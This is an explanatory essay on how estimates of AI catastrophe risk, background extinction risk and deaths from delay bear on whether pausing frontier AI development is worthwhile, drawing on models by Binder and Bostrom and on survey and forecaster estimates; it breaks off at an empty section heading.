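# How the level of AI risk determines the value of pausing frontier development

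## Pauses, catastrophe probabilities and hazard rates

A pause in frontier AI development is a deliberate halt or delay in building or releasing AI systems more capable than existing ones. Advocates want time for safety research because they think advanced AI might kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity. Critics point to the benefits the world would forgo during a pause, above all medical progress. If the risk is expressed as a probability, the two sides can debate whether a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is enough for governments and companies to delay development by a year, and whether the answer changes at 10 or 50 percent.

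How much a pause reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on both the initial probability and what safety research achieves during the pause. Suppose that a year of research removes a tenth of the danger, whatever its size. The year then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points if it starts at 1 percent, and by 5 points if it starts at 50 percent. If the research achieves nothing, the pause does not reduce the probability, even from 50 percent. The harm from waiting is much the same in all of these cases. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, and advanced AI might have saved some of these people had it arrived sooner.

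Models of the decision use up to four quantities. The first is the AI risk, which is the chance of the catastrophe. The second is the safety rate, the speed at which safety work lowers that risk, usually given as a proportion per year. At a safety rate of 10 percent, a risk of 20 percent falls to about 18 percent after one year and about 16 percent after two. The third is background risk, the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct from something other than AI, such as a war or an engineered pathogen. A well-behaved superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might reduce such dangers, so each year without one is another year of exposure. The fourth is the lives and income lost to delay. Bostrom concentrates on lives, while *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), looks at the services that customers of AI companies go without. Delay brings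 these losses, and the exposure to background risk, whether the AI risk is large or small.

How these losses compare depends on whose interests count. The person-affecting view counts only people who exist now. On this view, a death during a delay and a death in an AI catastrophe are the same kind of loss, so a pause is worthwhile only if it saves present people more life than they lose to the delay. The impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future. The loss from extinction then includes all later generations, so even a long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction slightly less likely.

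### Launch risk, hazard rate and probability by a date

"A 10 percent risk from AI" can mean at least three things. Bostrom's comparison with a heart patient helps separate them. The patient faces a one-time risk of death from bypass surgery, but also a small daily risk from the untreated disease, which accumulates for as long as the patient waits.

A launch risk, written *p*, is the probability of catastrophe in a model that treats the arrival of superintelligence as a single event. Like the risk of an operation, it has no time unit. Bostrom uses this model but grants that superintelligence may instead arrive through a gradual process of advances and releases. A hazard rate is the chance per month or per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet, and is more like the risk of a disease. Bostrom's summary of earlier economic work includes both kinds of risk. Binder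 (2021) weighs a one-off risk from superintelligence against accumulating background risk, while Jones (2024) has a planner choose how long to run an AI that carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

The third kind of statement is a probability by some date, like the chance that the patient dies before the end of the year. It depends on both the danger of the operation and its timing. If the surgeon moves the operation to January, the chance of dying in surgery this year drops to zero, although the operation is just as dangerous. Likewise, a pause that only delays the dangerous step until 2031 can lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The launch risk falls only if somebody uses the extra year to make the launch safer.

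Converting between rates and probabilities takes one formula. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe within that period is

P = 1 − e^(−H).

Gan's example is a hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year it adds up to 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once, so the later months matter only if the earlier ones passed safely. The correction is negligible over short periods but not over ten years. The cumulative hazard then reaches 1.2, which is too high to be a probability, and the formula gives about 70 percent.

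A catastrophe probability P corresponds to a cumulative hazard H = −ln(1 − P). The cumulative hazard is 0.105 for a probability of 10 percent, 0.693 for 50 percent and 1.386 for 75 percent. If safety research halves the hazard rate throughout a period with a 75 percent catastrophe probability, the cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.693. The probability therefore falls to 50 percent, rather than to the 37.5 percent that halving it directly would give.

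Rates also appear in policy proposals. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives an example of a possible rule that would limit each company to 1 percent existential risk per month. This limit is less strict than it may look beside the percentages in public debate, because a company that stayed exactly at it for 18 months would accumulate a hazard of 0.18, or about a 16 percent probability of existential catastrophe. Three such companies would reach about 42 percent if their hazards simply add.

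### Kinds of pause

A short pause lasts for a stated time, such as six months or a year. A conditional pause lasts until developers or regulators meet some condition, such as a system passing a set of safety tests. Nobody can know in advance how long that will take, and if the condition proves unattainable, the pause becomes permanent even though nobody chose that. A permanent halt gives up the benefits of more capable AI altogether.

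Actual proposals do not always fit one of these labels. According to Semafor, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* calls on the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research while the industry builds safeguards. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, but they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

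A permanent halt would mean never having superintelligence, whereas a one-year pause would mean having it a year later. Someone can think it a terrible mistake to forgo the technology forever and still support the pause, since it would delay most of the benefits by only a year and might make them more likely. Bostrom therefore treats the question of whether to ever launch superintelligence separately from the question of when to launch it.

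Pauses also differ in whether they stop development or deployment. A pause in development stops the training of more capable systems, while existing ones stay in use. In a pause in deployment, the developer has already built the new system but holds it back from general use. Bostrom finds that for many settings of his model the best course is to move quickly to AGI, roughly an AI with human-level abilities in all areas, and then to pause briefly before full deployment. One advantage of this order is that researchers can study the system awaiting release, while an earlier pause would leave them with weaker ones. But the system already exists by then, and if it can escape its developer's control, keeping it from customers offers only partial protection.

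The rules that Gan analyses include two pauses that look alike from outside. In the first, the company uses all its computing power to serve customers and does no capability or safety research. In the second, it moves the computing power that capability research had used into safety research. Both pauses delay the next system, but at least in Gan's model, only the second lets the company learn anything during the delay that could make that system less dangerous. This is because safety knowledge in the model comes only from computing power spent on safety research.

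Some proposals would slow development without halting it. The AI Futures Project suggests limiting companies to models at least nine months old for their AI research. Another of its options would reserve minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else, including building stronger models.

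### Published estimates of the risk

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, from 1,489 people, 51 percent gave a chance of at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who published at six leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and staff of the frontier companies are probably underrepresented.

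In the 2023 round, the median was 5 percent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a mean of 16.2 percent for that round, with the middle 90 percent of the 1,321 answers ranging from 0 to 70 percent. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors found in their paper on the 2023 survey that, depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Kauk also asked 241 language models the 2023 question and got a median of 10 percent, though he thinks the models probably reflect their training data, including published surveys.

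The general question, which Kauk reprints, concerns "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no date or condition attached. It combines two outcomes that have to be separated for some models. In Bostrom's model, for example, launch risk is the risk that everyone dies at once, so a respondent who put most of the 10 percent on a future in which people survive but are disempowered would enter a much lower number.

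Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with a strong record in prediction competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, assuming no other catastrophe came before the relevant kind of AI existed. Misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. The 11 individual forecasts ranged from 3 to 91.5 percent. The group also put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38 percent if someone develops AGI by 2070. That figure is higher partly because it assumes AGI arrives, and partly because it includes existential catastrophes that AI causes without a takeover.

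In the AI Futures Project's worked example, as Gan reports it, the probability of an irreversible loss of human control is 75 percent over the "takeoff", the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The takeoff lasts an estimated year and a half at full speed, with no regulation to slow it down.

Several researchers at AI companies have given personal estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The newspaper's summary gives the period as "this decade" instead, which is less than half as long and would more than double the yearly hazard. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher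 estimates of extinction: about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

For each estimate that comes with a period, the last column of the table divides the cumulative hazard by the number of months.

| Source and estimate | Event | Period | Condition | Average hazard per month |
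|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, median 10% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | None | No period to divide by |
| Irving, about 50% | Extinction | None | None | No period to divide by |
| Samotsvety, 25% | Takeover by misaligned AI | 2022 to 2100 | No earlier catastrophe | 0.03% |
| Hubinger, over 10% | Extinction | Ten years | None | At least 0.09% |
| Williams, 70% | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 3.3% |
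| AI Futures Project, 75% | Irreversible loss of human control | About 1.5 years | Takeoff at full speed | 7.7% |

The AI Futures Project's percentage is three times Samotsvety's, but its average monthly hazard is about 250 times as high. Hubinger's percentage is lower than Samotsvety's, but his average monthly hazard is higher. These averages are rough, since hardly anyone expects the danger to be spread evenly over the period. Samotsvety's forecasters would presumably place most of the danger in the years around the arrival of very capable AI, and in Gan's model the hazard rises as systems become more capable.

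Valuing a pause requires the probability of catastrophe both with and without it. Williams's 70 percent and the AI Futures Project's 75 percent assume that nobody slows down. AI Impacts did not ask the researchers it surveyed to assume this, so their answers allow for whatever regulation or delay they thought likely. Such answers fall somewhere between the probabilities with and without a pause, and don't show how far apart the two are.

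## When another year of waiting improves humanity's chance of survival

In Damon Binder's 2021 model, the only goal is for humanity to survive the arrival of superintelligence. Humanity can launch a superintelligence at any time. If the system is safe, it protects humanity from every other threat from then on, and if it is unsafe, everyone dies. Waiting may make the launch safer, but humanity remains exposed to background risk until then and may die out first.

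Let *b* be the background risk as a hazard rate per year, and *p*(*t*) the launch risk after *t* years of waiting. Humanity lasts until year *t* with probability e^(−bt) and then survives the launch with probability 1 − p(t). Its chance of surviving both is

S(t) = e^(−bt) × (1 − p(t)).

Suppose that safety work lowers the launch risk at a constant safety rate *r*, so that p(t) = p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk of launching today. A little more waiting then has two effects. The launch risk falls by *rp* per year, which is the gain. The cost comes from background risk, but only in the cases where the launch would have gone well, since otherwise everyone would have died anyway. That makes the cost b(1 − p) per year. Differentiating S(t) gives the same comparison:

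S′(t) = e^(−bt) × [rp − b(1 − p)].

Waiting improves the chance of survival as long as rp is larger than b(1 − p), or

p > b / (b + r).

The right-hand side is the break-even level. Humanity should keep waiting until the launch risk falls to that level, after which further delay does more harm than good.

Binder finds that humanity should launch when the proportional growth rate of the chance that the launch succeeds, 1 − *p*, equals the background risk, *b*. The chance of success grows by *rp* per year, so its proportional growth rate is *rp*/(1 − *p*), and setting this equal to *b* gives *p* = *b*/(*b* + *r*) again. Bostrom summarises Binder's result as a "proportional rate of safety improvement" equal to the background hazard. That rate refers to growth in the chance of success, so it differs from *r*, the proportional fall in the chance of failure. At a launch risk of 2 percent, an *r*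 of 10 percent raises the chance of success by only about 0.2 percent a year.

Binder's version also covers safety progress that speeds up or slows down, but the condition then shows only whether waiting a little longer helps. If research stalls for three years before a breakthrough, waiting may look pointless during the stall but still be right, because the breakthrough more than makes up for the lost time. The model also treats all successful launches as equally good and leaves out futures that are worse than extinction.

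### The break-even level and the length of the wait

In Binder's example, the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. Waiting another year improves humanity's chance of survival if the launch risk is above 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. If the launch risk is 10 percent today, a year's wait raises the chance of survival from 90 to 90.9 percent. If the launch risk is only 0.5 percent, the same wait lowers it from 99.5 to 99.45 percent.

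The table gives the break-even level for other combinations.

| Background risk per year | Safety rate 1% | Safety rate 10% | Safety rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 50% | 9.1% | 2.0% |

When the background risk is much smaller than the safety rate, the break-even level is roughly *b* divided by *r*. Multiplying the background risk by ten then raises the break-even level about as much as dividing the safety rate by ten. A launch risk of 5 percent justifies waiting in six of the nine cases, and a risk of 0.5 percent does so in three.

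The starting risk *p₀* does not appear in the formula for the break-even level. It affects only how long the launch risk takes to fall that far, which is

t = (1/r) × ln(p₀ / break-even level).

With Binder's numbers, the best launch dates are as follows.

| Launch risk today | Best wait | Chance of survival if launched today | Chance of survival with the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 weeks | 99.0% | 99.0% |
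| 5% | 16 years | 95.0% | 97.4% |
| 10% | 23 years | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| 50% | 39 years | 50.0% | 95.2% |
| 90% | 45 years | 10.0% | 94.6% |

In every row, humanity launches when the risk has fallen to about 1 percent. Two people who agree about *b* and *r* but put today's risk at 5 and 50 percent would therefore launch at the same level of risk, but the second would wait 23 years longer. Each doubling of the starting risk adds seven years to the wait.

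In the model, a higher safety rate can lengthen or shorten the best wait. Starting from a 10 percent launch risk, and with the same background risk, the best wait is 23 years at a safety rate of 10 percent. It is only 8 years at a safety rate of 50 percent, because most of the benefit of research comes sooner, and 9.5 years at a safety rate of 1 percent, because research achieves too little to justify a longer delay. Although 9.5 years is the best wait in this last case, it raises the chance of survival by only about 0.05 percentage points.

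These calculations assume that humanity can end the wait whenever it likes. A pause of a fixed length *T* has to be worthwhile as a whole, and compared with launching today, it is so if

p₀ > (1 − e^(−bT)) / (1 − e^(−(b+r)T)).

With Binder's numbers, a one-year pause improves humanity's chance of survival only if the launch risk is at least 1.04 percent. The threshold is 1.6 percent for a ten-year pause, 4.9 percent for fifty years and 9.5 percent for a hundred. At a launch risk of 10 percent, even a century-long moratorium would be better than an immediate launch, although much worse than ending the pause after 23 years.

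Binder also derives a limit on the wait that holds however fast or slow the safety research is. Even a perfectly safe launch in year *t* comes too late if humanity has already gone extinct, so the chance of survival is at most e^(−bt). After −ln(1 − p₀)/b years, this falls below 1 − p₀, the chance of surviving a launch today, so any longer wait is worse than launching now. For a launch risk of 10 percent and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the limit is 105 years. A permanent halt is a mistake in this model, no matter how dangerous the launch, because a background risk that never falls will eventually kill everyone. A supporter of a permanent halt would have to argue that humanity can make itself safe from the other dangers without superintelligence.

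### Why the level of AI risk matters at all

A break-even level exists because the gain from another year of research shrinks as the launch risk falls, while the background risk stays the same. If the background risk were zero, there would be no break-even level, and humanity should wait as long as research still reduced the launch risk, even from one in a million.

The result would also change if the yearly risk from waiting fell in proportion to the launch risk, so that it was *kp* instead of *b*, for some constant *k*. Another year of waiting would then improve humanity's chance of survival when rp > kp(1 − p), which simplifies to r > k(1 − p). When *p* is small, this is approximately r > k, so a launch risk of 0.1 percent would give nearly the same answer as one of 5 percent. Something like this could happen if most of the danger during a pause came from existing AI systems and the same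 research made both those systems and the future superintelligence safer.

The break-even level also depends on whose survival the decision-maker values. Binder points out that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's, and that its own is less secure. A government that fears a nuclear attack might put its own background risk at 1 percent a year. At a safety rate of 10 percent, it would accept a launch risk of 9.1 percent, nine times the level that is best for humanity in his example. Binder concludes that publishing a new safety technique could therefore raise the overall danger. If the technique cuts the launch risk from 15 to 8 percent, this government may decide to launch, whereas more cautious actors might have continued the research until the risk was near 1 percent.

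### Why the impersonal view puts survival first

Binder's model gives no weight to how soon the benefits of superintelligence arrive, even though these could be very large. The reasoning goes back to *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), which calculates the loss from delay on the impersonal view. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If an advanced civilization could support ten billion people around each, it would have 10^23 inhabitants. Each second of delay in settling the supercluster would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If the inhabitants were simulated minds running on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

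Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing extinction risk matters more than making progress as fast as possible, because extinction would prevent all of these lives, while a delay would prevent only the ones that would have come first. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, while an extra percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth in expectation. Reducing the risk by one point is therefore worth a delay of about 10 million years.

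According to the entry *Astronomical waste* on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Bostrom used the term for the cost of delay, but writers now often use it for the loss of the whole future through extinction.

In Binder's model, the lost time could be added to the background risk. For a future of *N* years, it would add about 1/*N* per year. If *N* is a billion, this is a million times smaller than a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, so leaving it out makes no practical difference. On the impersonal view, a delay is bad mainly because humanity might not survive until it ends. The conclusion is different on a person-affecting view, because people who die during the delay cannot benefit from what comes after it.

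The main objection is that the far future should count for less, or will probably be much shorter than a billion years. An annual discount rate of 3 percent makes an endless future worth about 33 years of present benefits. A one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk then justifies a delay of only four months. If life after a successful launch is so good that nothing before it matters, the break-even formula adds the discount rate to the background risk. With Binder's other numbers, the break-even level rises from 1 percent to 0.031/0.131, or about 24 percent.

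Discounting can also strengthen the case for a pause. If a year of life before the launch is as good as one after it, the same 3 percent rate lowers the break-even level slightly, to about 0.8 percent. The delay then postpones no improvement in the quality of life, and discounting only reduces the value of the protection superintelligence would give in later centuries. Bostrom found a similar reversal in his 2026 model of present people's lives. So discounting weakens the case for a pause only if superintelligence would make life much better as well as safer.

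As Bostrom notes in the 2003 paper, utilitarians usually reject this kind of discounting because they see no reason why suffering or happiness should matter less when it comes later. He thinks his conclusion survives some discounting, but a rate of 3 percent is clearly too high for it. Part of people's everyday discount rate reflects the chance that they will not be around to enjoy a benefit. The model already counts that chance in the background risk, so the discount rate should not include it again.

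The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the assumed size of humanity's future. According to Harris's *Summary*, he argues that reducing existential risk is less valuable when the risk is high, because humanity then probably has less of a future to save. If the risk of extinction were 20 percent in every century, humanity could expect to last another four centuries or so, and lowering this century's risk by one percentage point would add only about five years. If the risk were a constant 1 percent per century, the same reduction would add about a hundred years.

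Thorstad's argument is a weak objection to a pause when AI risk is high. With a launch risk of 10 percent and Binder's other numbers, another year of waiting is worthwhile if the future after a safe launch lasts longer than about a hundred years, even if the year itself has no value. The argument matters more when the launch risk is close to the break-even level, where the gain from waiting is tiny. It also depends on high risk continuing from century to century. In Binder's model, a safe superintelligence ends that risk, which makes a very long future possible again. Whether that is realistic depends on the sources of the background risk.

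### Estimates of background risk

Natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes probably add very little to the risk of extinction in any given year. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, and if the yearly risk from natural causes had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million. From this, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) conclude in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and likely below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.001 percent. Our survival so far is much weaker evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, which have existed for less than a century.

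Most estimates of these dangers are judgments. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them specialists and the rest "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events over short periods. Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, compares the superforecasters' median answers with estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. The superforecasters put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 0.074 percent from nuclear weapons, 0.012 percent from pathogens and 0.0043 percent from non-human causes such as asteroids. Ord put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2120 at 0.1 percent from nuclear weapons and 3.3 percent from engineered pathogens. His category is broader than extinction because it includes any permanent destruction of humanity's potential.

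The biggest disagreement is about pathogens. In another summary of the tournament, Bridget Williams lists six estimates for roughly the next century, ranging from 0.01 to 3.3 percent. The tournament's biological-risk experts gave 1.01 percent, over 80 times as much as the superforecasters. Only seven of these experts answered the final survey. The institute also recruited some of its experts through organizations that work on existential risk, so they may be more worried than their field as a whole.

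The superforecasters thought there was a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, about 50 times their estimate for extinction. Binder's model counts only extinction, so a war that kills a billion people does not affect the result unless the war also makes later extinction more likely.

The tournament also asked about extinction from all causes by 2100, and *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives a median of 6 percent among the specialists and 1 percent among the superforecasters. Subtracting the superforecasters' AI estimate leaves roughly 0.62 percent for everything else, although the three non-AI causes above add up to only 0.09 percent. The superforecasters may have allowed for unknown dangers or answered inconsistently.

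The last column of the next table gives the safety rate above which waiting another year improves humanity's chance of survival, if we take the AI estimate as the launch risk. This threshold comes from rearranging the break-even rule to r > b(1 − p)/p.

| Estimate | AI risk | Background risk per year | Safety rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, total minus AI | 10% | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| Tournament specialists, total minus AI | 3% | 0.04% | 1.3% |
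| Superforecasters, total minus AI | 0.38% | 0.008% | 2.1% |
| Superforecasters, three causes added up | 0.38% | 0.001% | 0.3% |

People who think AI is fairly safe also tend to think everything else is fairly safe. The superforecasters' estimate of AI risk is less than a twenty-fifth of Ord's, but for a pause to improve the chance of survival, safety progress needs to be only slightly faster on their numbers than on his. It can even be slower if one simply adds up the three causes. The AI estimates also include the possibility that superintelligence never arrives, so the risk from an actual launch would be higher and the required rate of safety progress even lower.

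All of these numbers are uncertain. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed the views of either group. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* argues that none of the combined forecasts of existential risk looks reliable, partly because nobody knows whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to events decades away. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits statistical distributions to the death tolls of past conflicts and gets a median yearly probability of extinction of zero, but this is weak evidence about a war with a large nuclear exchange or a modern engineered pathogen, because no past war involved either.

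Even so, the range is narrow enough to be useful. At a safety rate of 10 percent, background risks between 0.001 and 0.07 percent a year put the break-even level between 0.01 and 0.7 percent. Binder's background risk of 0.1 percent a year, which adds up to nearly 10 percent over a century, is higher than any of the four figures in the table. At the same safety rate, the break-even level would reach 10 percent only if the background risk were about 1.1 percent a year, or 67 percent over a century.

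### How much protection safe AI would give

The break-even rule assumes that a safe superintelligence removes the background risk completely. Bostrom gives some reasons to expect a large reduction. A superintelligence could warn leaders about the consequences of their decisions, help countries avoid wars and develop defences against new bioweapons. He also expects the background risk to grow as other powerful technologies appear, which would make waiting more dangerous.

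But Binder counts a system as safe if it does not kill everyone, and such a system would not necessarily keep the peace. An AI that obeys its users might help one government defend against a pathogen and another design one. Rival countries that had such systems could still go to war, with better weapons. The protection would then depend on who controlled the systems and whether their owners could make agreements that held.

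Bostrom's 2026 paper has a formula for present people's lives in which the risk of death falls to a lower level after the launch instead of to zero. The same mathematics works for extinction, if the goal is to make humanity last as long as possible. With a remaining background risk of *b₁* per year after a safe launch, waiting pays while

p > (b − b₁) / (b + r).

If superintelligence removes only half of the background risk in Binder's example, the break-even level falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If it removes none, the break-even level is zero, and if only survival matters, humanity should wait as long as research continues to make the launch safer.

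Protection from background risk counts against a pause only if it comes from the launch itself. During a pause, governments can improve vaccines and reduce their nuclear arsenals, and researchers can keep using existing AI systems for medical work. If such measures would halve the background risk even without superintelligence, a pause exposes humanity to only half as much of that danger, and the break-even level again falls by about half.

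## Counting the people who die during a delay

In Binder's model, the deaths that happen every day do not count against a pause, because humanity survives them. They do count on a person-affecting view, so Bostrom's 2026 model instead maximizes the average lifespan of people alive today.

He assumes that without superintelligence, people alive today would live another 40 years on average, which is a life expectancy of about 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. He also assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone at once, while a successful one would bring medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. People of that age have about a 0.07 percent chance of dying in any given year, and if this never rose, they would live another 1,400 years on average.

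Suppose the only options are to launch now or never. Launching then lengthens the average life if the launch risk is below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years is worth about 40 years.

### The best time to launch

The 97 percent figure is of little use for judging a pause, because a pause allows a later launch at a lower risk. To find the best launch date, let *m₀* be the yearly risk of death before the launch, which is 1/40 or 2.5 percent, and *m₁* the yearly risk after a successful launch, which is 1/1400. The launch risk *p* falls at the safety rate *r*, as in Binder's example. Bostrom states safety progress as the share *g* of the risk that disappears in a year. The two are related by r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10 percent a year means an *r* of 0.105.

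If the launch happens in year *t*, a person alive today can expect to live for another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) / m₁

years. The first term covers the years before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Differentiating gives

E′(t) = (e^(−m₀t) / m₁) × [m₁ + rp − m₀(1 − p)].

Waiting a little longer lengthens the average life as long as the expression in square brackets is positive, which means that

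p > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

This is Binder's rule with a person's risk of dying in place of humanity's risk of extinction, adjusted for the mortality that remains after the launch. If the launch risk is at or below the break-even level, the best choice is to launch at once. Otherwise the best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Each percentage point that safety work takes off the launch risk adds 14 years to each person's life expectancy, and the year of waiting adds one more. But each person also has a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch, which reduces life expectancy by 35 years if the launch would have succeeded and by nothing if it would have failed.

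The table gives the break-even level for different rates of safety progress, and the best wait for three starting risks.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Break-even level | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% | Best wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
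| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

At 10 percent progress, the break-even level is 19 percent, compared with about 1 percent in Binder's example. It is higher because a person's yearly risk of dying is 2.5 percent, 25 times the 0.1 percent that Binder uses for human extinction.

If the launch risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, launching today gives people 700 more years of life on average. The risk takes 8.8 years to fall to the break-even level of 32 percent. By then a fifth of the people in the model have died of other causes, but the safer launch raises the average to 774 years. Waiting for the risk to fall to 1 percent would take 76 years. About 85 percent of people would die before the launch, and the average would drop to 240 years.

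As in Binder's model, the wait is shorter when progress is very slow or very fast. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent, the wait is longest, at 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8 percent a year. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, a year of research adds half a percentage point to the chance of a successful launch, while 2.5 percent of people die, half of whom would have survived a launch. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, it reaches 1 percent after 1.7 years, and the remaining risk is too small to justify more deaths from waiting.

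Never launching is the best choice in this model only if the launch risk is above 97 percent and research does nothing to reduce it. If the risk falls at all, a launch eventually becomes worthwhile. For example, if the risk starts at 99 percent and falls by 0.1 percent a year, the best time to launch is after 58 years.

### Which death rate to use

By Bostrom's own figures, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.76 percent of a world population of 8.2 billion. An annual death rate of 2.5 percent would mean about 205 million deaths a year.

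The two rates differ because mortality rises with age. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, so a constant death rate would have to be 1/40, or 2.5 percent, a year. But most of them are young enough to have a low risk of dying this year and a much higher one in a few decades, so a constant 2.5 percent puts too many deaths in the early years and too few in the later ones. It would leave 8 percent of today's population alive after a century, when almost everyone will be dead. The current rate of 0.76 percent is too low for later years, and if it never rose, 47 percent would still be alive after a century.

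For a pause of a year or two, the current mortality rate is the better choice. Whether another year of waiting is worthwhile depends only on the deaths in that year, and the derivation above still works if *m₀* changes over time. The much higher mortality that the same people will face in 2060 does not affect the case for a pause in 2027.

Putting 0.76 percent into Bostrom's formula lowers the break-even level a good deal.

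| Yearly fall in launch risk | Break-even level at 2.5% mortality | Break-even level at 0.76% mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 39% |
| 5% | 32% | 12% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

At 10 percent progress, someone who thinks the launch risk is 10 percent should launch at once if they use Bostrom's numbers, but wait if they use the current death rate. His tables therefore make short pauses look worse for present people than they are.

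With a launch risk of 50 percent and progress of 5 percent a year, the best wait is 8.8 years if 2.5 percent of people die each year and 28 years if 0.76 percent do. The correct answer lies somewhere between, because the people the model counts grow older during a long wait and their death rate rises. A proper calculation would use the death rate for each age group.

Medical progress without superintelligence would instead reduce deaths during a delay. Bostrom's example is a breakthrough that slows age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Most people could then expect to live through a 50-year postponement, with no higher risk of dying during it than they now face over ten years. If mortality fell to 1/1400, then at least for someone who cares only about length of life, the break-even level would be zero, because the launch would no longer offer extra years of life.

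### Does a year's pause save more lives than it costs?

Two participants in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where people often debate AI risk, weighed a one-year pause against the annual death rate. About 0.7 percent of the world's population died each year before the pandemic. If advanced AI would have saved all of these people, a year's delay must raise the chance of a good outcome by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive.

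One participant thought a pause would easily do this if it came right around the arrival of AGI. Such a pause might improve the chance of success by ten percentage points or more, which would make it worthwhile even for someone whose elderly relative was dying of cancer. The participant also guessed that a one-year pause at that point would provide roughly half the benefit of a ten-year pause.

The other participant put the overall probability of doom at not much more than 10 percent, so a gain of ten points would mean removing nearly all of the danger in a single year. This person still found it plausible that a pause could gain 0.7 points, but doubted the explanations offered for how it would make AI safer. A commenter pointed out that both should use the probability of doom given that someone builds AGI, which is higher.

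The required gain is slightly smaller under Bostrom's formula. A person who dies during the delay loses the post-launch life only if the launch would have succeeded, and some people would die each year even after a success. With an annual death rate of 0.76 percent, the required gain is about 0.6 percentage points at a launch risk of 10 percent and 0.3 points at 50 percent.

The lower the launch risk, the larger the share of it that a year of safety work must remove to make up for the deaths during the pause. The required share is less than 1 percent when the launch risk is 50 percent, about 6 percent when it is 10 percent, and about a third when it is 2 percent. If the launch risk is below about 0.7 percent, even research that made the launch perfectly safe within a year would not make up for the deaths.

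The two participants agreed on the standard a pause must meet, and the one who estimated a lower risk did not rule out that a pause could meet it. They disagreed mainly about how much safer a year of research would make the launch.

### Impatience and the quality of life

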